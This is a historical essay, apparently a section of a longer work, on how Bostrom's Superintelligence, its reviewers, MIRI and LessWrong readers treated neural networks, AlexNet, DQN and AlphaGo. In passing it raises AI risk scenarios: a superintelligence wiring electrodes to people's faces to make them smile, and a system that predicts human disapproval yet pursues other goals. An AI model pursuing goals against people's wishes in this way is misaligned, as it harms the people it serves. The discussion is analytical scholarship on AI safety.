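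In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, which starts from learned systems. Taylor (2016) set out eight research areas for aligning advanced machine learning systems. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI talk about the project, discussed how to make highly capable AI act as intended if it resembled the machine learning of the time. MIRI treated this as a relatively pessimistic scenario, in which AGI might come soon and rest on methods not much better understood than deep learning. The research problems included ambiguous examples, harmful side effects and actions that people find hard to evaluate.

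## Neural networks as one technique among many in Superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) discussed neural networks favorably for a page and a half. The book reached far more readers than MIRI's agenda of December 2014, which came out five months later and didn't mention neural networks. Bostrom's discussion is in the first chapter, which covers the history of AI and what programs could do at the time. He praised neural networks for their advantages over symbolic AI, then presented them as one of many methods for approximating a single ideal, without ranking any of these methods above the others.

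### What Bostrom said in their favour

Bostrom's history starts with programs of the 1950s to 1970s that proved theorems or moved toy blocks around but failed on larger problems. Many relied on something like exhaustive search, which quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. With five axioms and one rule of inference, a program looking for a five-line proof has 5<sup>5</sup>, or 3,125, combinations to try. For a fifty-line proof, it has about 9 × 10<sup>34</sup>. The expert systems of the 1980s drew simple conclusions from facts and rules that people had entered by hand. The small ones were of little use, and the large ones cost too much to build and keep up to date. Interest in AI and funding for it collapsed twice over this period.

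Bostrom wrote that neural networks and genetic algorithms helped to revive AI research in the 1990s because they seemed less brittle than symbolic programs, which often produced complete nonsense if their programmers had made one slightly wrong assumption. Neural networks showed "graceful degradation", meaning that a little damage usually made their answers only a little worse. Bostrom thought it mattered even more that they could learn from examples and find patterns nobody had pointed out. In his example, a network trained on sonar recordings could tell submarines, mines and sea life apart more accurately than human experts, though nobody had worked out beforehand how the sounds differed. He gave no date or source for this example.

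Bostrom said that backpropagation had made it possible to train networks with hidden layers between input and output, and that faster computers then made such networks useful in practice. Researchers had since published more than 150,000 papers on neural networks, and he called them "an important approach in machine learning". He did not mention that networks with many layers remained hard to train for years after backpropagation. A reader who knew only this account would think researchers had solved the problem in the 1980s, and would not see what was new about AlexNet.

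Bostrom was less enthusiastic about neural networks in the endnotes. In one, he wrote that for many applications the learning in a neural network differs little from linear regression, a method of fitting a straight line to data that Legendre and Gauss developed in the early 1800s. This comparison is fair for a single unit that only multiplies and adds, but it poorly describes a network like AlexNet.

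### Maximum likelihood

After praising neural networks and genetic algorithms, Bostrom wrote that he didn't mean to "elevate them above the many other techniques in machine learning". He thought one of the main theoretical advances of the previous twenty years was the realisation that seemingly different methods are often special cases of the same mathematics. Many neural networks, for example, are classifiers that perform maximum likelihood estimation, which means choosing the settings under which the observed data would have been most probable.

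Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, and let $p$ be its chance of landing heads. The probability of that exact sequence is $p^7(1-p)^3$, which is about 0.0010 if $p$ is 0.5, 0.0022 if $p$ is 0.7, and 0.0005 if $p$ is 0.9. The probability is highest when $p$ is 0.7, so 0.7 is the maximum likelihood estimate.

In a neural network, the weights take the place of $p$. Suppose a network classifies sounds from a submarine, a mine and a whale, and gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of getting all three right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. A small change to the weights makes the three probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, which raises the product to 0.448. Training favors the new weights because the product is higher, even though the submarine's correct label now has a lower probability. Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained AlexNet in essentially this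 way, so Bostrom's description fits AlexNet, although he didn't mention it.

In Superintelligence, Bostrom grouped neural networks with decision trees, logistic regression and other algorithms that learn to classify from examples. He said that each has strengths and weaknesses that people can study mathematically. The algorithms differ in how much time and memory they need, the assumptions about the data built into them, how easily people can add outside knowledge, and how transparent they are. Bostrom didn't say how neural networks compare on any of these.

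In 2008 Yudkowsky complained that promoters of neural networks contrasted them with rigid logic and left out every other method. Bostrom drew the same contrast but included the other methods a page later. His correction is sound, but it doesn't help predict which method would outperform the others. For example, AlexNet and the Tokyo entry it easily beat were both classifiers trained on examples. Bostrom's list of differences also leaves out how much a method improves with more data and faster computers. He mentioned only in a parenthesis that machine learning had "benefited enormously" from faster computers and large datasets.

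### The ideal Bayesian agent

Bostrom saw one ideal behind all these methods, a perfect Bayesian agent that makes the best possible use of the information it has. The agent starts by assigning a probability to every possible world, or complete way things could turn out, and gives simpler worlds more probability. Bostrom compared the probability to sand spread evenly over a sheet of paper, on which simpler worlds have larger areas. When an observation rules out a world, the agent takes the sand from that area and spreads it evenly over the rest of the paper.

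If there are only three possible worlds, the simplest might cover half the sheet and the other two a quarter each. The agent then sees something that rules out one of the smaller ones. The remaining worlds cover a half and a quarter of the sheet, so their probabilities become two thirds and one third.

The agent also needs a utility function to choose between actions. Suppose one action leads to a utility of 6 in the simpler world and 0 in the other. Its expected utility is 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 0 = 4. A second action leads to utilities of 3 and 9 in the same two worlds, so its expected utility is 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 9 = 5, and the agent takes the second action.

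Nobody can build this agent, because there are far too many possible worlds. Bostrom gave the example of worlds that contain only a single computer screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each permanently on or off. Even this subset has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> worlds, which is more than the number of computations anyone expects to take place in the observable universe. He therefore described AI as "a quest to find shortcuts", in which researchers give up some accuracy or generality for something that runs on a real computer.

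Maximum likelihood is one of these shortcuts. It keeps only the explanation that best fits the data. If a coin has landed heads on its only toss, the maximum likelihood estimate is that it always lands heads. A Bayesian who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely would weigh them all and put the chance of heads next time at two thirds. With ten thousand tosses the two estimates nearly agree, which is one reason a crude method can do well when data are plentiful.

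Bostrom illustrated the ideal with Bayesian networks and related models, which researchers had worked on for the previous couple of decades. These models suit the ideal well because they represent probabilities explicitly. His view here was close to Yudkowsky's and MIRI's. None of this counts against neural networks, but someone who judges methods by how closely they resemble the ideal will tend to find Bayesian networks more interesting. Neural networks resembled it less, though they were the method improving fastest in 2012.

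### The state of the art

Bostrom's survey of what AI could do runs from hearing aids to stock trading. Neither the chapter's main text nor its endnotes name AlexNet, deep learning or DeepMind, though these, or neural networks in general, would have been relevant in several places.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who was struck that AI could do nearly everything that requires "thinking" but little of what people and animals do without thinking. Bostrom's examples of the second kind were analysing visual scenes, recognising objects and controlling a robot. He wrote that these had proved challenging, though researchers continued to make a fair amount of progress, "aided by steady improvements in hardware". The online guide *Superintelligence Reading Group* said more briefly that tasks such as identifying objects had turned out to be hard. This is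 right as history, but as a description of 2013 it omits that object recognition had just had its best year.

Bostrom wrote that modern speech recognition was based on "statistical techniques such as hidden Markov models", and that it worked well enough for him to have dictated parts of the book. A hidden Markov model treats a recording as the product of a sequence of speech sounds that can't be observed directly, and the program looks for the sequence most likely to have produced it. Bostrom's description was correct but left out deep networks. By 2012 several large research groups were using them to judge how well each snippet of audio matched each speech sound, and a hidden Markov model to combine the results. When Mnih and his colleagues introduced DQN in December 2013, they could point to breakthroughs that deep learning had already brought in both speech recognition and computer vision.

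In a table of game-playing programs, Bostrom wrote that Gerry Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon reached championship level in 1992 through temporal difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning, and by playing against itself. He didn't say that the part that learned was a neural network. The network estimated the chance of winning from a position, and training moved each estimate towards the one it made a move later. DQN's training target uses the same idea, and Mnih and his colleagues discussed TD-Gammon as a forerunner.

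The omission is small, since table entries have to be short. But Bostrom had described neural networks as good at recognising patterns and classifying things, and nothing in the chapter suggests that they could also choose actions. A reader who knew that TD-Gammon used a neural network would have been less surprised when neural networks learned to play Atari games. Bostrom did mention in an endnote that programs had recently become better at learning from simulated games how to evaluate a position, and that many of the algorithms would probably work for other games too.

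By 2012, the Zen Go programs had reached 6 dan in fast games, the level of a very strong amateur, and Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year. Bostrom wrote that if this continued, they might beat the human world champion "in about a decade", or around 2022. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, and Ke Jie, who was ranked first, in May 2017.

Bostrom was careful to make the forecast depend on the trend continuing. The trend broke because the method changed. Zen used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many games from it, largely at random, and spends more time on the moves that do well. DeepMind kept the tree search and combined it with deep networks. The steady gain of one dan a year was a reasonable guide to how fast people would refine the old programs, but it did not reflect the much better component that had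 become available in a neighbouring field.

The forecast still appears in the 2016 paperback. The typesetters' date on its pages is 2 February 2016, six days after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over the European champion, so it was probably too late to change the table. Wilson (2017), in *Review of: Bostrom, Nick. Superintelligence*, updated the paperback's account by mentioning AlphaGo and Google's switch to a "machine learning" approach to translation. Bostrom had already described translation programs that learned from texts in two languages, without needing linguists. Google changed the kind of machine learning it used, from statistical models of phrases to neural networks.

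Bostrom was tempted to speculate that general reasoning might need only a surprisingly simple algorithm, as chess had. This remark has held up better than the chapter's forecast. He noted that complicated methods may be the best available only because nobody has found the simple one. Astronomers, for example, kept adding circles to Ptolemy's model of the heavens until Copernicus put the sun at the centre. Bostrom didn't connect the idea with neural networks, but it is close to what alarmed Yudkowsky about AlphaGo two years later.

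### What he could have known in 2013

The book came out in July 2014, but Bostrom seems to have finished the research in about October 2013, judging by the latest dates in it. His expert survey ended in May 2013, and the bibliography includes a web page that he consulted on 29 October. In the German translation, *Superintelligenz* (2014), he names Tianhe-2 as the most powerful supercomputer, which it became in June 2013. If he did finish in October, he couldn't have cited DQN, which DeepMind made public that December, but he had a year in which to add AlexNet.

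Bostrom's notes are more current on other subjects. Those on the genetics of intelligence cite several papers from 2013, while those on neural networks cite the original work on backpropagation, a textbook from 2003 and another from 2012. In one note he mentions how popular university courses on machine learning had become, but he attributes this to a "hype-wave" of big data, inspired by Google and by the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films.

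In the acknowledgements to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thanks Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, and the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber for extensive discussions. He doesn't say there what they discussed, and DeepMind had published very little by then, so the acknowledgements are weak evidence that he had seen the Atari work and chosen not to mention it.

Outside the first chapter, the index of the 2014 edition lists neural networks on only four pages of the main text, and it has no entry for deep learning or DeepMind. The index is incomplete, though, since it also omits Geoffrey Hinton, whom Bostrom named in a note. In chapter 2, Bostrom gave neural networks as an example of a technique inspired by the brain. As a separate example, he said that machine learning had taken from brain science the idea of organising perception in a hierarchy. Deep networks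 do something similar, with early layers that respond to edges and later ones that respond to whole objects, so he was describing part of deep learning without using the name. The omissions in chapter 1 are good evidence of what Bostrom thought a survey of AI needed in 2013, but much weaker evidence of what he thought about deep learning after it had had more successes.

The best defence of the chapter is that the rest of the book doesn't depend on it. Bostrom wrote in the preface that he was not arguing that AI was on the threshold of a big breakthrough, or that anyone could predict one with precision. Most of the book is about what happens after a machine becomes more intelligent than people, whatever the method, and a survey of the field could leave out one contest and still support that discussion. However, readers who were not computer scientists learned from the chapter which methods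 to have in mind when they read the later chapters, and for most of them it was the only such survey they would read.

### What the reviewers said

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on common-sense reasoning, reviewed the book three months after it came out. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, called the first three chapters very good and the best survey of the material he had seen. He found them well informed and balanced, though he expected some readers to disagree with some of the judgments. He didn't complain that neural networks were missing, two years after AlexNet. At least one expert in the autumn of 2014 therefore did not find Bostrom's treatment eccentric, though someone who worked on neural networks might have been more critical.

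One of Davis's objections to the later chapters bears on machine learning. Bostrom had argued that it would be very difficult to give a computer human values, because a programmer would have to define a moral term down to operations on the machine's memory. He compared this with the difficulty of computer vision. Davis replied that vision is a central problem of AI, and that Bostrom was assuming people would solve it. He argued that if a machine can learn to see, or to manipulate people, it can also learn what people consider moral, and he found it hard to see what would then stop its designers from getting it to follow that morality. He suggested telling it to do nothing that a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of.

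The first half of this reply has held up well. AlexNet learned to recognize leopards without being given a definition of one, and today's language models can identify what most people would disapprove of without a definition of that either. The second half is weaker, because a system can predict disapproval accurately and still pursue other goals. Soares and Fallenstein were working on this problem when they asked how an AI could learn values and not merely facts about them.

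Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, found the book clearer, more rigorous and "markedly more up-to-date" than earlier writing on the long-term risks of AI. He wasn't comparing it with machine learning research. Brundage revised his review in July 2015, five months after DQN appeared in *Nature*, but he didn't discuss neural networks. He quoted Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, who doubted that more computing power and knowledge would produce enormously greater intelligence. Bengio thought AI research might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity that also limits people, which could explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite their bigger brains. At least in that passage, he was disputing the idea of an intelligence explosion, not Bostrom's description of the field.

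Neil Lawrence, who works on machine learning, criticized Bostrom's book in *review of superintelligence* (2016). He noted that the public now equated machine learning with AI, so people largely saw the book as being about machine learning, whether or not Bostrom had intended that. Lawrence thought the book's most ironic omission was data. In his view, deep networks relied on old methods that had failed to match people in the 1990s for lack of data, and all the recent successes were "just more compute and more data" rather than the result of a clever new idea. Much of that data was personal, and he thought society could influence the development of AI through its rules on data.

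Lawrence exaggerated when he said that the book didn't address this at all. Bostrom had listed scarce data among the reasons early AI failed and had credited large datasets with much of the later progress. But he mentioned data only in passing, without analyzing its role, and did not present the combination of old networks, more data and faster chips as a route to general AI. Lawrence also played down the new ideas, though AlexNet's designers needed several of them to train a network of that size.

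Lawrence also objected to the final goals that Bostrom's machines pursue. Most learning systems have an objective function, a number that training is meant to raise or lower, but he said that such functions work only for simple tasks like classification and don't correspond well to the final goal of an intelligent system. For example, training AlexNet raised the probability it gave to the correct labels, but the finished network has no goal of labeling photographs and would do nothing to get more of them. DQN is a harder case, because it picks the action with the highest predicted reward. It is still far from the ideal agent in Bostrom's first chapter, which has a utility function written down separately from its beliefs.

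## Bostrom's case against brain-inspired AI

In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated neural networks as one method among several. Later in the book, he argued that what he called neuromorphic AI, which uses some of the brain's principles without faithfully copying any brain, would probably be less safe than the alternatives. In September 2014, two months after the book came out, he gave a shorter and plainer version of the argument in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public.

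### The five routes

In the article, Bostrom described five ways people might reach superintelligence. He said several should eventually succeed and that nobody knew which would be first. He ranked the routes by how good they would be, so he could consistently have thought that the worst one was the most likely.

Bostrom thought the brain runs on a limited number of basic mechanisms, perhaps very few, and that steady research should eventually find them all. Before then, someone might build a working AI by the neuromorphic route, which combines the mechanisms already known with purely artificial methods. The result need not look much like a brain. He left open whether imitating the brain was more likely to succeed than a purely artificial approach, since people learned to fly with machines that don't flap their wings but first mastered fire by copying natural fires.

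In the second, mathematical route, researchers work out from first principles what an intelligent program has to do, with little or no help from biology. In the book, Bostrom thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that someone with the right insight could soon use an ordinary personal computer to write a program that would improve itself to superintelligence.

The brute-force route uses fast computers to replace much of the insight that would otherwise be needed. The main example is a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary algorithm. Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of intelligence this way. He assumed that the world's animals have 10<sup>25</sup> neurons between them and that the simplest model of a neuron needs 1,000 operations per second. Running a billion years of evolution in one year would then take 10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup>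 = 10<sup>37</sup> operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 managed about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If computers became ten times faster every 6.7 years, as they had in recent decades, they would need more than 130 years to reach that speed. A search that aimed directly at intelligence would need much less computing power, but Bostrom couldn't say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10<sup>5</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>.

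Whole brain emulation, which Bostrom called "barefaced plagiarism", copies one particular brain. Technicians would preserve the brain, slice it thinly and scan the slices. Software would trace the connections between neurons, and a computer would run the resulting model. This would require much better microscopes and computers but no theory of how thinking works. Bostrom cited an assessment that the technology might be ready around the middle of the century.

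The last route is to make people smarter, for example by genetic selection, and let them build AI. Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most 11.5 IQ points, and that repeating the choice over several generations would add far more. Smarter people would build superintelligence sooner, which leaves less time to prepare. But he thought that controlling an AI depends more on foresight and less on trial and error than building one does, so extra intelligence would help more with control. In The Conversation he called making people smarter perhaps the most attractive route.

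### Copying without understanding

Bostrom argued against neuromorphic AI because its builders could copy a mechanism that already works without knowing why it works. Builders who start from first principles have nothing to copy, so their machine is unlikely to work until they understand it. In The Conversation, Bostrom compared this to an exam, where a student who works out the answers probably understands the subject better than one who copies them from a classmate.

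The argument also depends on the idea that making a system safe requires understanding it. Bostrom wanted to be able to prove theorems about how a system would behave as it became more intelligent, which nobody can do for a system they can't describe. He therefore preferred the mathematical route to the neuromorphic one. He objected to brute force for the same reason, since massive hardware can partly replace mathematical insight.

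This differs slightly from the argument Muehlhauser had described a year earlier, which was about whether people can inspect a finished system, because Bostrom was asking what they need to understand to build one. If a route to AI requires such understanding, even careless or hurried builders must gain some of it to succeed.

The link between understanding a design and making it safe is the weaker part of Bostrom's argument. He himself wrote that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, would as far as anyone could tell destroy the world if a computer could run it, even though AIXI has an exact mathematical definition. But that definition did let people work out the danger without building AIXI, which is an advantage over discovering it afterwards.

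The builders of a brain emulation would also be copying something they didn't understand, which complicates the argument. Bostrom nevertheless expected neuromorphic AI to be worse, because an accurate emulation would inherit the motives of the person whose brain it copied, whereas an AI that borrowed only a few of the brain's methods would have no reason to care about anything people care about. He didn't find human motives entirely reassuring, since people can be selfish and cruel and nobody knows how a person would behave with superhuman powers.

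| Route | What the builders must understand | Human motives by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics from first principles | How the whole system works | No |
| Whole brain emulation | How neurons work, but not how they produce thought | Yes, if the copy is accurate enough |
| Neuromorphic AI | Some of the brain's principles | No |
| Brute-force search | How to run the search and score the results | No |

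Neuromorphic AI therefore has the main drawback of emulation but not its main advantage. Bostrom was comparing average safety, and he accepted that some mathematical designs would be less safe than some neuromorphic ones.

### Why a push for brain emulation might backfire

Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* discusses which technologies people should speed up or slow down. Anyone who thinks brain emulations would be easier to control than other AI may want to fund emulation research. Bostrom replied that funding it to reach the best outcome could lead to the worst one, neuromorphic AI. To emulate a brain, researchers need good models of different kinds of neuron and of small networks in the cortex. People building neuromorphic AI could use the same models and stop much earlier, because they don't need an accurate copy of anyone's brain.

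Bostrom called this a "technology coupling", a term he owed to his colleague Carl Shulman, meaning that progress on one technology tends to bring about another. He also worried about a second coupling. Other kinds of AI would eventually be more powerful than emulations, so humanity would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of that AI.

Invented figures show how demanding this makes the case for emulation. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if people build AI by the mathematical route. If emulations come first, suppose the chance is 10 percent when they arrive and 20 percent when AI follows, because emulations help make that second step safer. The total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, slightly better than 30 percent. But suppose the chance is 50 percent if a push for emulation produces neuromorphic AI instead. The push then reduces the overall danger only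 if it ends in emulation more than nine times in ten.

Bostrom gave no such figures and admitted that the strength of the coupling was debatable. He thought promoting emulation made most sense for someone who was very pessimistic about controlling AI and not too worried about neuromorphic AI or the second transition. Extra funding would also change the order of arrival only if the two technologies were otherwise going to arrive at about the same time. For those who still wanted to promote emulation, he suggested in an endnote that funding better brain scanning was probably safer than funding better models of neurons, because emulation requires scanning and the models are more directly useful to AI designers.

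He also tentatively concluded that faster progress in computer hardware was undesirable, because it would bring AI sooner and favour brute-force methods that people could use without much understanding. He saw little chance of slowing that progress, because the industry had so much money at stake. The chips used to train AlexNet were made for video games, by companies that were not concerned with whether AI or brain emulation came first.

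### Where deep learning fits

Deep learning has something in common with three of these routes. In The Conversation, Bostrom listed some of what people already knew about the brain: it is a neural network, learns through reinforcement, and handles perception in a hierarchy. DQN, which had been public for nine months, combined all three. Bostrom didn't mention DQN, but by his description it was already a modest neuromorphic AI.

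The brain also inspired later methods. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, traces attention to the human attentional system and dropout to the randomness of neural activity. Attention lets a network focus on part of its input. Dropout, which AlexNet used, switches off units at random during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Cannell wrote that some deep networks had developed internal representations similar to those in the cortex.

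Neural networks borrow only loosely from the brain, and most of the progress in them didn't come from neuroscience. The brain is not thought to learn by backpropagation. The researchers who made deep learning work mostly tried out designs on computers and kept whatever lowered the error.

Deep learning uses a lot of computing power, as brute-force search does, but backpropagation calculates which way to change every weight, whereas evolution works by trial and error. Testing AlexNet's 60 million weights one at a time would take about 60 million runs of the network on the same photograph. Backpropagation gets the same information from one forward pass and one backward pass.

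KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, put the chapter up for discussion on LessWrong. In one of the highest-voted comments, Paul Christiano said he thought Bostrom's estimate for repeating evolution might be many orders of magnitude too high. Modern neural network training saves work in proportion to the number of weights, up to a point, and he suggested that a similar trick could speed up simulated evolution by a factor of 10<sup>10</sup>. Using short tests instead of whole lifetimes might save another factor of 10<sup>5</sup>. He thought there was more than a 1 percent chance that a good theory of evolution would make the project feasible with the computers of 2014, and he found this frightening.

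Another reader objected that nobody knew how to design the tests. A program that had to pass them might find specialised tricks and never become generally intelligent. This is a fair objection to simulated evolution, and it applied to DQN, which got better at Breakout and nothing else. Still, Christiano had identified a weakness in Bostrom's account of brute force, because a search can need far less computation than evolution even if the searcher doesn't understand what it finds.

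Deep learning is least like the mathematical route, though it uses plenty of mathematics. Training follows an exact rule for reducing a clearly defined error, but nobody derived from theory that a network of AlexNet's design would beat its rivals by ten points. Bostrom had noted that a machine built by either the neuromorphic or the mathematical route could learn most of what it knows, so learning doesn't show which route a system belongs to.

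Bostrom objected to both neuromorphic AI and brute force because their builders can succeed without fully understanding what they have built. The same is true of people who train large neural networks, so the exact place of those networks in the scheme matters less than it might seem.

### How much he foresaw

The best evidence that the argument was prescient is that the leading AI systems came about this way. Their developers can't fully explain how they work, and interpretability teams at DeepMind and Anthropic have given up on complete explanations and now pursue more limited goals. Bostrom's remark that large amounts of hardware can substitute for deep insight describes the years after 2012 well. He was also right that an AI could use ideas from the brain without being recognisably brain-like.

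Bostrom was less accurate about where brain-inspired systems would come from. He expected new discoveries about the brain to guide AI research, and he warned that emulation projects might supply them. Today's leading models didn't come from emulation projects, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Advice to fund scanners rather than models of neurons would have made little difference to the companies that built deep learning systems.

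The exam comparison doesn't fit deep learning perfectly either. A student who copies an answer doesn't know the method. Researchers who train a network know the training method in detail, because they wrote it, but they don't know what the network has learned. More neuroscience might eventually explain a trick that someone had copied from the brain, but it wouldn't reveal what a particular network had learned. That requires tools for examining trained networks, which Muehlhauser had recommended. In these passages Bostrom mostly recommended a different route.

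His warning was also broad, covering both brain-inspired and brute-force methods. It left out little except AI derived from first principles, and nobody had come close to general AI that way. Yudkowsky had already counted opacity against neural networks in 2008. Bostrom added a comparison between routes and a reason to expect the less safe ones to be easier, which is that they require less of researchers. That reason has held up better than his account of how neuromorphic AI would arise.

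### What he said before and after the book

Seventeen years earlier, Bostrom had given brain-like learning a much larger role. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), he argued that superhuman AI might arrive by about 2033. He dismissed the rule-based system Cyc as unlikely to convince any sceptic. He thought it more promising to find out how the brain learns, build an artificial network that learns the same way, and let it gain experience through cameras, microphones and robot limbs.

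Building brain-inspired AI would be hopelessly difficult if every human ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, so Bostrom collected evidence that most don't. When researchers rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom concluded that the cortex starts out as a fairly general learning device and that the brain might need only two or three learning rules. Yudkowsky reasoned similarly in a 2013 conversation with Amodei and in his 2016 reaction to AlphaGo.

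Bostrom also argued that AI had disappointed people for so long because researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had computers about as powerful as an insect's brain, and got roughly insect-level results. The failures were therefore weak evidence of what would happen once computers were fast enough. Yudkowsky never answered this argument in his posts of 2007 and 2008, though it was by then ten years old.

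Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists might know enough of the brain's basic principles by 2012. AlexNet succeeded that year, but not for the reason he gave. He had written that backpropagation worked well for networks of up to a few thousand units but didn't scale, and that it needed more detailed feedback than the real world usually provides. He preferred Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two units that are active together, probably combined with learning from reward. He was right that hardware would be important, but the learning rule that benefited from it was backpropagation. AlexNet used it to train a network far larger than a few thousand units, with feedback from photographs that people had labelled.

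The paper has very little about safety. Bostrom called it contentious whether programmers could guarantee that superintelligent machines would be harmless, and expected people to build them anyway. He didn't suggest that a brain-like machine would be more dangerous than any other. By 2014 he was asking a different question about the same technology, so the book's warning doesn't show that he had stopped expecting it to work. But he had become less committed to early dates, and in a 2008 postscript he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

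In March 2015, a few weeks after DQN appeared in *Nature*, Bostrom gave a talk at the TED conference, mostly about superintelligence and how to control it. He also briefly described a "paradigm shift" in AI research, according to the transcript in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*. He said programmers used to put knowledge into machines by hand and got out only what they put in. Now they wrote algorithms that learned, often from raw sights and sounds, which he compared to what a human infant does. One of his two examples was a system that could learn to play any game on the Atari console.

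This gave DQN too much credit, since DeepMind trained a separate network on each game and some of the networks played badly. Bostrom did say that machines were still nowhere near a person's ability to learn and plan across different areas, and that the cortex had "algorithmic tricks" nobody could yet match. In the book's first chapter, by contrast, learning systems were one part of a long survey.

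Bostrom left out the ranking of routes and the warning about copying the brain. The dangers he described came from an AI's goals. For example, a superintelligent machine told to make people smile might fix electrodes to their faces. He proposed building an AI that uses its intelligence to learn what people value and is motivated to act on it. He didn't say how to check whether a system trained on raw data had acquired that motivation, although his earlier worry about building things without understanding them would have applied most directly there.

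## What LessWrong said about DeepMind and the Atari results

When Google bought DeepMind, LessWrong readers argued at length about the company, mostly about who would control the technology. A year later, they had a much shorter discussion of DeepMind's Atari results, mostly about how the technology worked. This was a few weeks before Bostrom described the results at TED.

### What a search finds

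The first four threads in this table are the main results of searching LessWrong for AlexNet, ImageNet, deep learning, DQN and Atari between September 2012 and December 2015. The AlphaGo thread is there for comparison. Scores are upvotes minus downvotes and can still change because people can vote on old posts.

| Date | Subject of the thread | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2014 | Google's purchase of DeepMind | 33 | 133 |
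| 30 January 2014 | Press coverage of DeepMind's ethics board | 19 | 12 |
| 30 September 2014 | Reading group on *Superintelligence*, week 3 | 17 | 139 |
| 26 February 2015 | The Atari paper in *Nature* | 19 | 19 |
| 27 January 2016 | AlphaGo | 24 | 122 |

None of these is from 2012 or 2013, but that is weak evidence that nobody discussed AlexNet when it was new. LessWrong's monthly archives list posts by title, and the longest thread about DeepMind doesn't have the company's name in its title. People also talked in open threads, which collected remarks too small for their own posts. The open thread that began on 25 January 2014 drew 318 comments. Readers could also discuss AlexNet without naming it, as one did in 2015 by citing "Krizhevsky et al."

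Judging by their titles, two posts from the last twelve days of January 2014 were about DeepMind, and three were about AIXI or the method of prediction it uses. The DeepMind posts scored 33 and 19, while the other three scored between 3 and 7. A post on logical uncertainty, one of MIRI's research topics, scored 48. So readers were interested in MIRI's kind of mathematics, but they also paid attention to a company that was building working systems.

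### Google's purchase of DeepMind

The user who started the January 2014 thread grouped DeepMind with Google's other recent purchases, including the robot maker Boston Dynamics, and asked whether anyone had had "a polite word" with Google about not killing everyone by accident. Readers replied that Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, knew about the risks, and so did Jaan Tallinn, a major MIRI donor with ties to DeepMind. One reader thought the purchase might even delay dangerous AI, if Google bought up AGI startups and put their programmers to work on smart cars. DeepMind instead kept developing general learning methods, and *Nature* published its second Atari paper 13 months later.

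Several readers wanted to know whether Google was trying to build AGI. One quoted Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which singled out Google because its co-founder Larry Page was interested in "real AI", though Yudkowsky believed the work was still basic research. Another recalled Muehlhauser's remark in October 2012 that Google didn't have an AGI team. Someone replied that DeepMind had long-term AGI ambitions and was working on game-playing AI as an intermediate step, and that this work was probably more relevant to AGI than OpenCog. This reply was the thread's clearest comment on DeepMind's technical work, but it didn't mention neural networks, although the first Atari paper had come out the month before.

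Two days after the thread began, MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) reported that Google had paid more than $400 million for DeepMind, mainly for its researchers. Yoshua Bengio estimated that the world had only about 50 deep learning experts, many of them still graduate students, and that DeepMind employed about a dozen of them. Google had already hired Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's designers, and some of his students. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, said the company had offered to run Hinton's models at 100 times the size of anyone else's.

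MIT Technology Review also described the Atari results and quoted Bengio's explanation of reinforcement learning, which he compared to getting a grade on a test without being told the answers. This short article explained more about DeepMind's methods than LessWrong's main exchanges about the company did. The article also raised the question of what the first company to own a "true AI" would do with its power. Bengio told people not to worry, because companies wanted deep learning for particular tasks and were still far from AI.

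### Whether MIRI's warnings applied to DeepMind

Much of the thread was about whether Google should listen to MIRI. One reader suggested that Google's best people spend two weeks talking to MIRI and then each write a report on whether to take it seriously. Another compared this to making physicists at CERN spend two weeks with a self-taught stranger who thought their particle collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Someone replied that the collider had been given independent safety reviews, and that MIRI's scenarios deserved the same.

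A sceptic then asked readers to imagine several teams designing nuclear power plants before any exist. One team warns that every reactor will explode like an atomic bomb unless it has a very fast control system. The other teams' reactors can't explode that way because the reaction slows down as it heats up, a feature the worried team's design lacks. In the same way, the sceptic argued, MIRI's warnings were about the kind of AI that MIRI had in mind and might not apply to anyone else's.

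This argument depends on what kind of AI people were building, so it could have led to a discussion of neural networks, but the next commenter joked that MIRI's imaginary counterpart was staffed by dropouts and former theologians and never produced a design. In the comparison, the other teams also have knowledge that AI researchers didn't have. A reactor designer can calculate that heat will slow the reaction, but nobody could name a feature of DQN that would keep a far more capable successor safe.

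Another reader doubted that anyone clever enough to build the first AGI would miss an argument that MIRI's supporters could follow. Legg's career suggests that people can know the argument well, take it seriously and try to build AGI anyway.

### Legg's interview and the ethics board

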